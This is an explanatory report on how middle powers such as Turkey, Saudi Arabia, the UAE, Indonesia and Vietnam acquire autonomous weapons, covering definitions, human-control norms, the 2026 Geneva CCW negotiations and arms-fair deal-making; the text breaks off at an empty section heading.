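# How middle powers acquire autonomous military systems, and what this does to international norms on human control

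## What is a middle power, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

A middle power is a state that has considerable regional or diplomatic influence but is not a great power. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Indonesia and Vietnam all buy, build or sell uncrewed aircraft and munitions, some of which can carry out part or all of an attack without an operator. Since the mid-2010s, governments have debated how much control people must keep over the use of force, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva, where decisions need consensus. Whether that debate matters in Turkey or Vietnam depends partly on what kind of states they are and partly on what their weapons actually do.

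### Who counts as a middle power

*The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds no consensus definition of a middle power, no accepted thresholds and no agreed list. *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) traces the modern term to the end of the Second World War, when Canadian and Australian officials wanted a say in the new United Nations and needed a name for states that were neither great powers nor "utterly powerless".

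Analysts who use the term "middle power" usually weigh a country's material and military capability, its regional influence, its conduct in multilateral bodies, and whether its government describes it as a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly that list but then adopts a narrower usage, in which an "AI middle power" is an influential jurisdiction that hosts no developer of the most advanced AI models. That usage is now common in writing on AI policy, but it has nothing to do with weapons.

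Capability alone does not clearly identify middle powers. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores 27 countries and territories on their power in Asia, and its *Asia Power Index Key Findings Report* (2025) classes those with at least 10 points but fewer than 40 as middle powers. The institute's country pages, *Indonesia* (2026) and *Vietnam* (2026), rank the two states ninth and twelfth, with 21.7 and 20.0 points, so both qualify. But in 2025 the category ran from Brunei to Japan and included Russia, so belonging to it shows little about a state, and the index does not score Turkey or the Gulf states. Global rankings do not solve the problem, because scholars apply them selectively. Robertson and Carr point out that Saudi Arabia ranks ninth in the world for military spending, yet the literature on middle powers commonly leaves it out.

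Most scholars since the 1990s have put more weight on conduct, describing middle powers as outward-looking states that work through multilateral bodies and behave as good citizens of the international system. Robertson and Carr compared those assumptions with what six self-described middle powers, including Turkey and Indonesia, had done over two decades. They found that the theory no longer helped to distinguish these states from others or to explain them, and concluded that scholars should retire the term. Defining middle powers by their good behaviour also makes it circular to explain that behaviour by their status as middle powers.

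Self-description is the simplest criterion to check but also the easiest to abuse. In 2013 Turkey and Indonesia joined Mexico, South Korea and Australia in MIKTA, a grouping whose foreign ministers embraced the middle-power label. Elmalı's *Middle Powers as Agencies of Multipolarity* presents Turkey as a "responsible middle power", but its publisher is the research centre of Turkey's state-run international broadcaster, so the paper is good evidence only of how Turkey wishes to appear. *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice* treats the label as a way for status-anxious states with no real prospect of becoming great powers to set themselves apart.

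The dispute over criteria reflects a change in the states themselves. The older middle powers, chiefly Canada, Australia and Norway, were rich liberal democracies. Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, contrasted them with "emerging" middle powers, which were recently democratised, more unequal, influential in their regions, and inclined to reform the international order without overturning it. But Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam are not democracies, and "recently democratised" no longer fits Turkey well. Higgott (2026), who helped to write the behavioural definition in 1993, now calls the "good international citizen" model outdated and says it was always overstated.

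Authoritarian governments often also use foreign policy to stay in power. The same government may arm clients in a neighbouring war while hosting peace talks and taking an active part in UN committees. The classic model predicts that a middle power will back new restraints on weapons, as Canada and Norway did when they championed the treaty against landmines. That prediction may not hold for authoritarian middle powers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

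O'Sullivan, Mitter and Yusuf's *Middle Powers*, the framework for a Harvard research project, leaves good behaviour out of its definition. It defines a middle power as a state that stands between the United States and China without being "entirely formally committed" to either, has an economy that matters to its region, and has both a stake in global issues and the capacity to influence at least one of them. Turkey, a NATO member, qualifies because of the word "entirely". The framework's thirteen cases include all five states named above but not Canada or Australia. Robertson and Carr report that some other scholars would apply the term only to those two countries, so the two lists have no member in common.

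The Harvard definition is more useful for studying arms acquisition, because a state that has not tied itself to one camp can buy from several and need not accept any single supplier's terms. By that standard, and by most others, Turkey and Indonesia are the clearest cases. Both belong to the G20 and call themselves middle powers, and most analysts agree. Saudi Arabia has the G20 seat and the military budget, but the literature does not consistently treat it as a middle power. The UAE and Vietnam are borderline. Neither belongs to the G20, the group from which Patrick selects middle powers, and *Balancing Without Allying* (Vu-Thanh and Huynh, 2026) describes Vietnam as a middle power constrained by weaknesses at home and US–Chinese competition abroad. The report includes the UAE for its wealth and readiness to use force beyond its borders, and Vietnam as a cautious buyer that borders China.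 Together, the five states cover most of the ways a state below the top rank can acquire advanced weapons: domestic industry, joint production, imports, and deals that begin at an arms fair.

### What the definition of an autonomous weapon takes in

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, has one of the most widely used definitions of an autonomous weapon. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, describes weapons that "can select and engage one or more targets" without further human action once someone has activated them. Sari (2026) compares this definition with the one in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and shows that the wording is nearly the same. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on their own definition in Geneva, according to AFP's *UN agrees text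 on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

An autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary guided missile in how its target is chosen. A missile crew picks a particular ship or building, while the user of an autonomous weapon supplies what the ICRC calls a "target profile", a general description that sensors can match, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar. The weapon strikes when something matches, so the user does not choose the specific object and may not know which object it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

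None of this is new or requires artificial intelligence. Sari gives the example of Phalanx, a US Navy gun system that entered service in 1980 to protect ships. During an engagement it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input.

News reports often confuse autonomous weapons with armed drones and loitering munitions. An armed drone is a reusable uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and usually releases them on the command of an operator, who may be a thousand kilometres away. A loitering munition is an expendable drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself in striking a target. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, counts at least 15 militaries that field them. The term does not specify whether a person or the weapon picks the target. Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapons. The standard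 example is the Harpy, an early model that attacks radars without human intervention. Manufacturers present most other loitering munitions as weapons that a person supervises or commands.

The ICRC lists AI decision-support systems, which process large amounts of data to help commanders decide, as a military use of AI separate from autonomous weapons, with its own risks. A program that only suggests targets does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, however persuasive its suggestions are, because a person still has to order the strike.

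### One drone, three configurations

The table takes as its example a generic attack drone with a camera, an autopilot, an onboard computer, a warhead and a radio link to an operator. It shows one plausible way to divide the five functions of an attack between the operator and the software.

| Function | Operator attacks | Software suggests | Software attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Autopilot flies the route; operator can steer | Autopilot | Autopilot |
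| Searching | Operator watches the video | Software scans the video | Software scans the video |
| Recognising | Operator | Software marks likely vehicles; operator checks them | Software |
| Choosing a target | Operator | Operator picks one of the marked vehicles | Software, within limits the crew set before launch |
| Striking | Operator gives the command | Operator gives the command; software steers to impact | Software |

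Only the right-hand column meets the definition, although the airframe, camera and warhead are the same in every column. The crew may need only a menu option or a software update to go from "software suggests" to "software attacks".

If the operator picks a tank, the radio link fails, and the software then follows that tank and hits it, the drone is outside the definition because a person chose the target. If the software chooses the target and the operator has ten seconds to cancel, the weapon is autonomous because it can strike without further human action. Directive 3000.09 expressly includes such supervised weapons. A drone is also autonomous if its crew sends it to destroy armoured vehicles in one grid square, because the crew has chosen only a class of target and the software chooses the vehicle. The chair of the Geneva talks read the negotiated wording the same way, according to a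 United Nations transcript from September 2026.

A drone is harder to classify if it has an autonomous mode that its crew never switches on. The American and ICRC definitions both depend on what the weapon "can" do, so they would cover the drone from the day it is delivered. But judging a particular strike depends on the setting the crew used. Bode describes this ambiguity in the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. STM first advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes", and later stated that the operator fully performs its missions. Both statements could be true. Bode concludes that many loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval. The evidence is open-source, and much of it comes from the makers' own descriptions, so it better supports claims about how the weapons are designed than about how they are used.

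Sales language can also mislead. Makers often call a drone autonomous because it takes off, follows a route and lands without a pilot. That is true in every column of the table and concerns only the first row. A buyer's press release announcing an "autonomous" drone therefore does not show who chooses the target, which is the important question.

### Human control, and how a rule reaches a state

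Human control means that people exercise judgement over the use of force and can intervene in it. Many states call this "meaningful human control". Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, describes a spectrum from weapons that need a person's approval for each shot, through weapons that a person can still stop, to weapons that strike without meaningful human input.

The quality of human control also varies at any one point on that spectrum. An operator who approves every target the software marks is formally in charge but may exercise little real control. Bode finds this problem in air defence, where operators have become passive supervisors who may get a couple of seconds to approve or stop an engagement, relying on a system they do not fully understand. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.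 Distance makes control harder still with loitering munitions. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can stay up for 15 minutes to six hours and fly 5 to 50 kilometres, long enough for the scene to change after launch. So a weapon can fall outside the definition of autonomy and still leave its operator with very little control.

A norm is a shared expectation of proper behaviour, which may or may not be written into law. A law is binding even if no one shares the expectation behind it. Bode distinguishes legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, which are often unwritten understandings among states of what is appropriate. Legal and social norms can differ. States have repeatedly endorsed the general idea that people should control the use of force, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons sets how much control is enough.

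An international rule can influence a state in three ways. The most visible is formal acceptance, when a government ratifies a treaty, endorses a declaration or votes for a resolution, because these acts leave a record that outsiders can check. Ratifying Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges a state under Article 36 to carry out a weapons review, a legal check of each new weapon before use, while voting for a UN resolution creates no comparable duty.

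A supplier can also attach a rule to a sale. It may impose an end-use condition, a promise from the buyer about how it will use the weapon and whether it may pass it on. It may also build the rule into the product, for instance by shipping a drone without the software that lets it strike unprompted. Sales can spread permissive habits as easily as restrictive ones. Ngô warns that Southeast Asian forces will import a supplier's doctrine through hardware, software and training courses, including a pace of fighting and a threshold for force that suit the supplier. Outsiders seldom see the contracts, so evidence about these rules tends to be thin.

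A state's forces may also follow the rule in practice, whether or not the state has signed it. Bode argues that practice has already shaped the norm on human control. Eighty-nine states operate air defence systems, and in this account the way states designed and used such weapons over decades has unintentionally made a reduced human role seem acceptable. Scholars disagree about how far practice can change a norm. Practice is also the hardest of the three routes to observe, because wreckage or a video of a strike rarely shows which mode the crew had selected. It can also differ from a government's formal position. An army may use the autonomous mode although its government voted for human control at the UN, or commanders who distrust the software may keep an operator in control of each strike although their government has refused every proposed text.

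## Which rules on human control exist, and which of these states have accepted them?

### The laws of war and the duty to review weapons

The rules that bind the most states predate the debate on autonomous weapons and do not mention human control. Under the laws of war, anyone who plans or orders an attack must distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to every weapon. They bind, through treaty or custom, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Indonesia, Vietnam and Qatar, which has bought armed drones from Turkey. Governments disagree about whether a commander can fulfil these duties when software picks the target, and therefore about whether new rules are needed.

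Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state party to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty covers acquisition, it applies to middle powers that import weapons as well as those that make them. The UAE, which has ratified the protocol, must review a Turkish loitering munition before adopting it. No treaty requires Turkey, which has not ratified, to review the munition before selling it.

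The article sets no method for the review, and no state has to publish its findings or submit them to anyone, so outsiders rarely learn whether a review took place. This matters most during procurement, when a ministry specifies how people will work with a weapon and carries out its legal review. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held a briefing on that stage in March 2026, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the events around that month's Geneva talks.

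Reviews work poorly for weapons that change after delivery. A ministry may approve a drone whose software only suggests targets, then receive an update a year later that lets the software attack. States meeting in Geneva have not settled whether such an update needs a new review. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, France and the United States both name the review of modified systems as unfinished work. They disagree about much else, so the gap is probably real and not just a bargaining position.

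### From eleven principles to an agreed text

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each on a type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, and it has met every year since.

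Its first substantial product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held accountable. States that develop or buy such weapons should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. The principle closest to a requirement for human control is looser than supporters of such control wanted. It calls for "human-machine interaction" that ensures compliance with the law, but this interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could plausibly argue that engineers satisfy the principle by setting limits at the design stage.

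The principles are political commitments, and states have no duty to report on them. India regards the later Geneva text as building on the principles. In September 2026 it suggested that the expert group become a place where governments discuss how they apply the principles at home.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more demanding mandate, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" and revised it over thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group officially adopted the result on Friday 4 September 2026, though the chair "stopped the clock" that evening, which lets a meeting overrun without changing its date.

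Press reports described this as an agreement among 128 states. The CCW has 128 parties, but consensus in Geneva means only that no party present objected. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 53 states had spoken in their own name at the session by the final morning. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, but its tallies are based on public statements.

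The definition is the most concrete thing the group agreed on. Paragraph 25 of its report covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that are jointly "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and said the group had considered and declined proposals to define it by purpose or primary function. Like the American and ICRC definitions, the agreed one therefore covers a weapon even if its crew never uses its autonomous mode.

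The reference to loss of life was not in the previous December's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It looks like a way to exclude weapons aimed at equipment, but the chair stated that "capable of" governs the manner of engagement. On that reading, a munition built to destroy radars still counts if its strike can kill the radar's crew. The current text does exclude an attack on a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people planning the attack have identified, such as a particular formation.

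Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises a different problem. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so that a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not become part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the later wording, "operating together", means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, in combinations that nobody fixes in advance. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review merely because it can send data to an autonomous weapon. Sari says it is unclear whether the negotiators intended this. If they did, the extra reviews would fall to a state that buys radars, command software and munitions from different suppliers and connects them itself.

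The remaining elements divide autonomous weapons into those that states should prohibit and those they should regulate. They provide for "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability when something goes wrong. The wording combines "control", the term treaty supporters favour, with "judgment", the term the United States prefers. Italy's delegation understood that people could exercise either directly or indirectly. On that reading, a commander could set the limits of a mission and then watch.

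The final text was weaker than the draft delegations had on Monday of that week. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last fifteen hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Other governments confirmed the general picture on the record, without naming anyone. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the absence of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. The chair's summary lists a softer requirement, that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapon in different circumstances.

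Some protections remained. In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the definition or reduce its scope, and the chair's reading of "capable of" keeps the definition broad. France still counted clear prohibitions among the agreed elements.

Turkey joined the consensus on conditions that show how little a state may give up by doing so. On the last day, its delegate told the group that Turkey would not block consensus, on several understandings. Turkey understood "must" in the text to restate existing obligations and to apply to each state only as far as that state is already bound, "including in case of states such as Turkey" that have not joined Additional Protocol I. On this reading, the paragraph on legal reviews adds no duty for Turkey. Turkey also did not accept that the formulations reflect customary law, which would bind it without a treaty.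 It said that references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The elements are not binding, so Turkey's reservations changed no legal duty. But the reservations make it harder to argue later that the text expresses a rule Turkey has accepted.

### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended with its report, and the CCW's parties had to decide at their review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November, what would follow. By September, 76 states had backed treaty negotiations based on the group's text, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. Automated Decision Research notes that these states endorsed versions of the text from before the final session, which were stronger than the one the group adopted. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that midway through the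 conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument.

Russia and the United States had set out their positions in September. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions. Its delegate supported human control in principle but held that each state should choose its form. He or she saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on weapons that Russia believed might reduce the harm of war. The United States proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how governments apply the law. At the conference, according to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

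Peru chaired Main Committee II, which dealt with proposals for new protocols and with autonomous weapons. Peru's ambassador therefore had to look for a mandate that every delegation could accept.

The European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland, together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, led the push for a legally binding protocol. Austria argued that another round of deliberation would not resolve the open questions. Switzerland also wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining legally and politically binding parts. France could support negotiations and offered to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. The United Kingdom emphasised preserving the consensus reached in September.

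*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the opening Monday in a dispute over the rights of observers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for an organisation that wants binding rules, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the motives in this account are less certain than the wording. The table shows how the central phrase changed.

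| Stage | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
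| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change removed a commitment. "Protocol" would have meant a binding text, "negotiate" usually refers to talks meant to produce one, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have fixed at least part of the content. Russia reportedly objected to that last phrase, although the CCW's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

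The Group of Governmental Experts has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The parties put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. The group is to make a recommendation on this, and is due to meet in March and August 2027.

Under the 2023 mandate, the group worked on "elements of an instrument", and it must now write a whole instrument. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold considers the CCW route closed. The Swiss description fits the new task, since with a whole instrument to write, the group cannot easily spend two years on general discussion. But the mandate does not oblige a state that opposed a treaty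 in 2026 to accept one in 2028.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and Jurist also names both. But the final objections in Løvold's narrative are Russian, and the Associated Press story in Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes the softer result to Russia's opposition. There is good evidence that the United States preferred a weaker mandate, but it is not known whether it would have blocked "negotiate" without Russia, because Russia's refusal meant that it never had to.

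Smaller opponents of a treaty benefit from the consensus rule in the same way. Turkey had said on record in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument, but a state in its position can stay quiet while a great power takes the blame. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations would have got them by majority vote, but under consensus they could only offer concessions, and each concession gave the objectors a reason to wait for another.

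Panama had suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention as another way forward. It allows a majority of the parties to call a special conference on a new protocol. A single state could not prevent that conference but could still block the protocol, which would have to be adopted in the same manner as the convention, by consensus. The other route is the General Assembly, where states vote.

### Voluntary texts from Washington and the summits

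Alongside the Geneva process, governments have written rules for themselves or in less formal groups. The most influential is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, which binds only the American armed forces. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately left this standard flexible, so that it can require different things for a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city.

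The directive permits autonomous weapons. Its main requirement is that senior officials review and approve most of them before formal development begins and again before the forces field them. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions and that its use will comply with the law. Some categories are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A middle power that copied the directive would establish a chain of responsibility inside its own ministry but could still approve any weapon it liked.

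In February 2023 the United States offered other governments a shorter set of commitments, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The version that opened for endorsement that November calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, and training that makes personnel aware of automation bias. It also says militaries should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. No body monitors whether states comply. The first draft also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November version does not.

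By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Of the six states considered here, only Turkey appears to have done so. Its endorsement is less surprising than its resistance in Geneva might suggest, because the declaration rests on existing law and leaves each government to judge its own conduct. Turkey's delegate asked for roughly the same in the Geneva text.

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the REAIM summits at The Hague in the same month as the declaration. The summits included companies and researchers as well as governments. One advantage over the declaration was that China attended, and in 2023 both China and the United States endorsed the first "call to action". In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that went further on human involvement.

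Neither did so at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its text, which affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom were among the 35. It is unclear whether any of the six states endorsed the text, and summit texts have no treaty depositary to keep an authoritative list.

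The fall from about 60 endorsing states to 35 is weak evidence that governments have turned against human control, since a state may stay away because the text is longer, because its allies did, or because its officials had no instructions. But it weakens the summits as a route for great-power norms, because neither Washington nor Beijing, whose lead a middle power might follow, endorsed the latest text.

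### Formal acceptance by six states

Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, and parties to the CCW can block or shape whatever its expert group produces.

| State | Party to the CCW | Party to Additional Protocol I | Position in the 2027–2028 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Yes | No | Full, with a veto |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Full, with a veto |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Full, with a veto |
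| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Full, with a veto |
| Indonesia | No | No | Observer |
| Vietnam | No; signed in 1981 but has not ratified | Yes | Observer |

The three Gulf monarchies have formally accepted more of these rules than the other states, contrary to what the older theory of middle powers as good international citizens would predict. They ratified the protocol in the 1980s and the CCW in the 2000s, before any of them could have had autonomous drones in mind. The ratifications are evidence of a legal duty, but little evidence of how seriously a ministry in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi takes that duty when it buys a drone.

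Turkey is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but not to Additional Protocol I, which contains the main treaty duty to review new weapons. Vietnam has joined Additional Protocol I and must review the weapons it imports or builds, but it has no vote in the Geneva talks on rules specific to autonomous weapons. Indonesia is a party to neither treaty, although it is bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions and customary international law.

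If the experts produce a protocol in 2028, Indonesia and Vietnam could not join it without also joining the CCW itself, which requires every new member to accept at least two of its protocols. Neither government would come under formal pressure to join. The Gulf states and Turkey would also have to opt in, because CCW members are bound only by the protocols they have accepted.

Under Article 8 of the convention, all states, members or not, are invited to a special conference on a new protocol and can take full part in it. At such a conference, Indonesia and Vietnam would have the same say as Russia over the text, including the power to block consensus.

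## What do arms fairs do for buyers and sellers of autonomous systems?

An arms fair is a trade exhibition where weapons makers show their products to officials who may buy them. SIPRI's archived project *Arms marketing, militarization and symbolic representation* treated fairs as places to network, present new technology and secure contracts. Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Indonesia and Vietnam each host at least one large fair. Where legal review must come before adoption, it matters how far a purchase has gone when a minister publicly signs a document at a fair.

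### From the stand to the contract

A purchase that starts at a fair usually goes through some or all of these steps, though a ministry that already knows the product may skip several.

| Step | What the buyer gets | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A look at the product and its catalogue | No |
| Live demonstration | A view of it working, in conditions the seller chose | No |
| Delegation meeting | Prices, delivery dates, offers of local production | No |
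| Memorandum of understanding | A signed statement of what both sides intend | Usually not to buy or sell, though clauses on matters such as secrecy may bind |
| Trial | Results from the buyer's own crews and range | Only on the terms of the trial |
| Contract | A price, a quantity and a schedule | Yes, though it may take effect only after an advance payment or an export licence |
| Delivery | Weapons, training, spare parts | It fulfils the seller's main duty; any end-use conditions continue |

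A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding, so a "memorandum" with a price and a delivery date may bind both sides, while an "agreement" may bind neither. Newspapers rarely print the text, so a reader who sees that two companies "signed a deal" cannot tell whether it belongs in the fourth or sixth row of the table.

A demonstration is a worse substitute for a trial when the weapon is autonomous than when it is a rifle. The seller of a loitering munition can show it finding and hitting a lone vehicle on an empty range. A buyer also needs to know how the software behaves near things it should not hit, such as a bus or a tractor, and that takes many runs in conditions the seller did not pick. A trial is also the natural time for a legal review, because the ministry then has test results but has not yet committed money.

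### The Gulf fairs

Abu Dhabi hosts IDEX, an arms fair, every two years alongside a naval fair, NAVDEX. The 2025 event ran from 17 to 21 February and drew 1,565 companies from 65 countries, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed inaugurates biggest edition of IDEX in Abu Dhabi* (2025). At the end, the Tawazun Council, the state agency that buys for the UAE's defence ministry and security services, announced 55 deals worth 25.15 billion dirhams, about $6.8 billion. That was 10% more than in 2023, according to Aletihad's *IDEX and NAVDEX 2025 conclude with total of Dh25.15 billion in deals* (2025).

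The buyer itself published these figures and called them signed contracts, so they are firmer than most fair totals. But they are a poor guide to sales of advanced weapons. Gulf Today's *55 contracts worth Dhs25.15b signed at IDEX and NAVDEX in Abu Dhabi* (2025) lists awards from the last day, including 30 million dirhams to maintain submarine cables, 25 million for technical support of army vehicles, and 68.8 million for inspection boats.

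The fair also did little to open the UAE market to foreign sellers. Hit 96.7's *UAE signs deals worth AED 3.97 billion at IDEX* (2025) reported that 3.825 of the 3.97 billion dirhams signed on the first day went to local contracts. The companies counted as local included a dredging company and Thales Emarat, the UAE arm of a French group. Over the five days, national companies took 68% of Tawazun's contracts, according to Aletihad.

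TradeFairDates' *Arms Fairs* lists the next IDEX for 25 to 29 January 2027. Abu Dhabi also hosts UMEX, a smaller fair for uncrewed systems, which it held in January 2026.

Saudi Arabia's World Defense Show is newer and its totals are harder to interpret. The General Authority for Military Industries (GAMI), a government body, founded the show and held the third edition in Riyadh in February 2026. GAMI's *World Defense Show 2026 Concludes with Record International Participation* (2026) reports 1,486 exhibitors from 89 countries, 513 official delegations, 355 live demonstrations and 60 announced deals with a stated value of about 33 billion riyals ($8.8 billion). GAMI named no buyer, seller or product for any of the deals, and its governor spoke of "agreements and partnerships", so the total may include both firm orders and promises to talk about building a factory.

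### One figure, three descriptions

SAHA Expo ran in Istanbul from 5 to 9 May 2026, with 1,763 companies according to Xinhua's *Türkiye's defense expo records 8 bln USD in deals, Erdoğan says* (2026). On the opening day Haluk Görgün, who heads the state's defence procurement secretariat, told reporters he expected contracts worth about $8 billion, according to Anadolu Agency's *SAHA 2026 eyes $8B in export deals* (2026). On 8 May Haluk Bayraktar, who chairs the organising body, announced that companies had already reached nearly that sum. Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense firms clinch $8B in deals* (2026) called the whole amount "export contracts".

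President Erdoğan, speaking the same day, gave a different breakdown. He counted 182 agreements with a "total business volume" of $8 billion, of which $6 billion was "export-oriented", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish firms sign nearly $8 billion in deals at SAHA 2026* (2026). By his figures, a quarter of the supposed export contracts by value were not for export, and "export-oriented" is itself a loose term. He also said Turkish firms had exported $2.871 billion in the first four months of the year, so the five-day fair had apparently produced about twice as much export business as four months of shipments.

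The deal total for an arms fair is not a measure of purchases, because it adds up money that companies may receive at different times and with different degrees of certainty. A contract signed at the fair may pay out over ten years, and nobody publishes a follow-up that subtracts the agreements that lapsed.

The number of meetings is also a poor guide to sales. *SAHA Expo 2026* (2026), by SETA, a Turkish think tank close to the government, reports about 30,000 meetings between companies during the fair, or roughly 165 for each agreement.

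### Jakarta and Hanoi

Jakarta hosted Indo Defence in June 2025. Vietnam's newer fair holds its third edition from 10 to 13 December 2026 at Gia Lâm Airport in Hanoi, with British, Russian, Japanese and Turkish firms among those registered (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam Int'l Defence Expo 2026 draws 189 exhibitors from 36 countries*, 2026). The defence minister chaired a full rehearsal of the opening ceremony on 5 December (VietNamNet, *Vietnam defence expo opening ceremony undergoes first full rehearsal*, 2026).

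Even simple counts from arms fairs may be unreliable. Before Vietnam's 2024 defence expo, VietnamPlus' *Nearly 200 exhibitors to join Vietnam int'l defence expo* gave the number of countries as 27. *DoD participates in Vietnam Defense Expo 2024*, written afterwards by an American officer (Bell, 2024), put it at more than 50. The counts may have confused exhibitors with visiting delegations.

The Vietnamese ministry describes its aims as defence diplomacy, trust between countries and the growth of its own industry, and it fills part of the halls with Vietnamese products. Its list of what exhibitors may bring, published in VietNamNet's *Vietnam International Defense Expo 2026 unveils military equipment lineup* (2026), groups "autonomous systems" and AI-powered military solutions with hypersonic missiles and new radars as advanced technology. Officers who use the list as a guide to the halls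 will see autonomy presented as something a modern force acquires.

### A drone in Bamako

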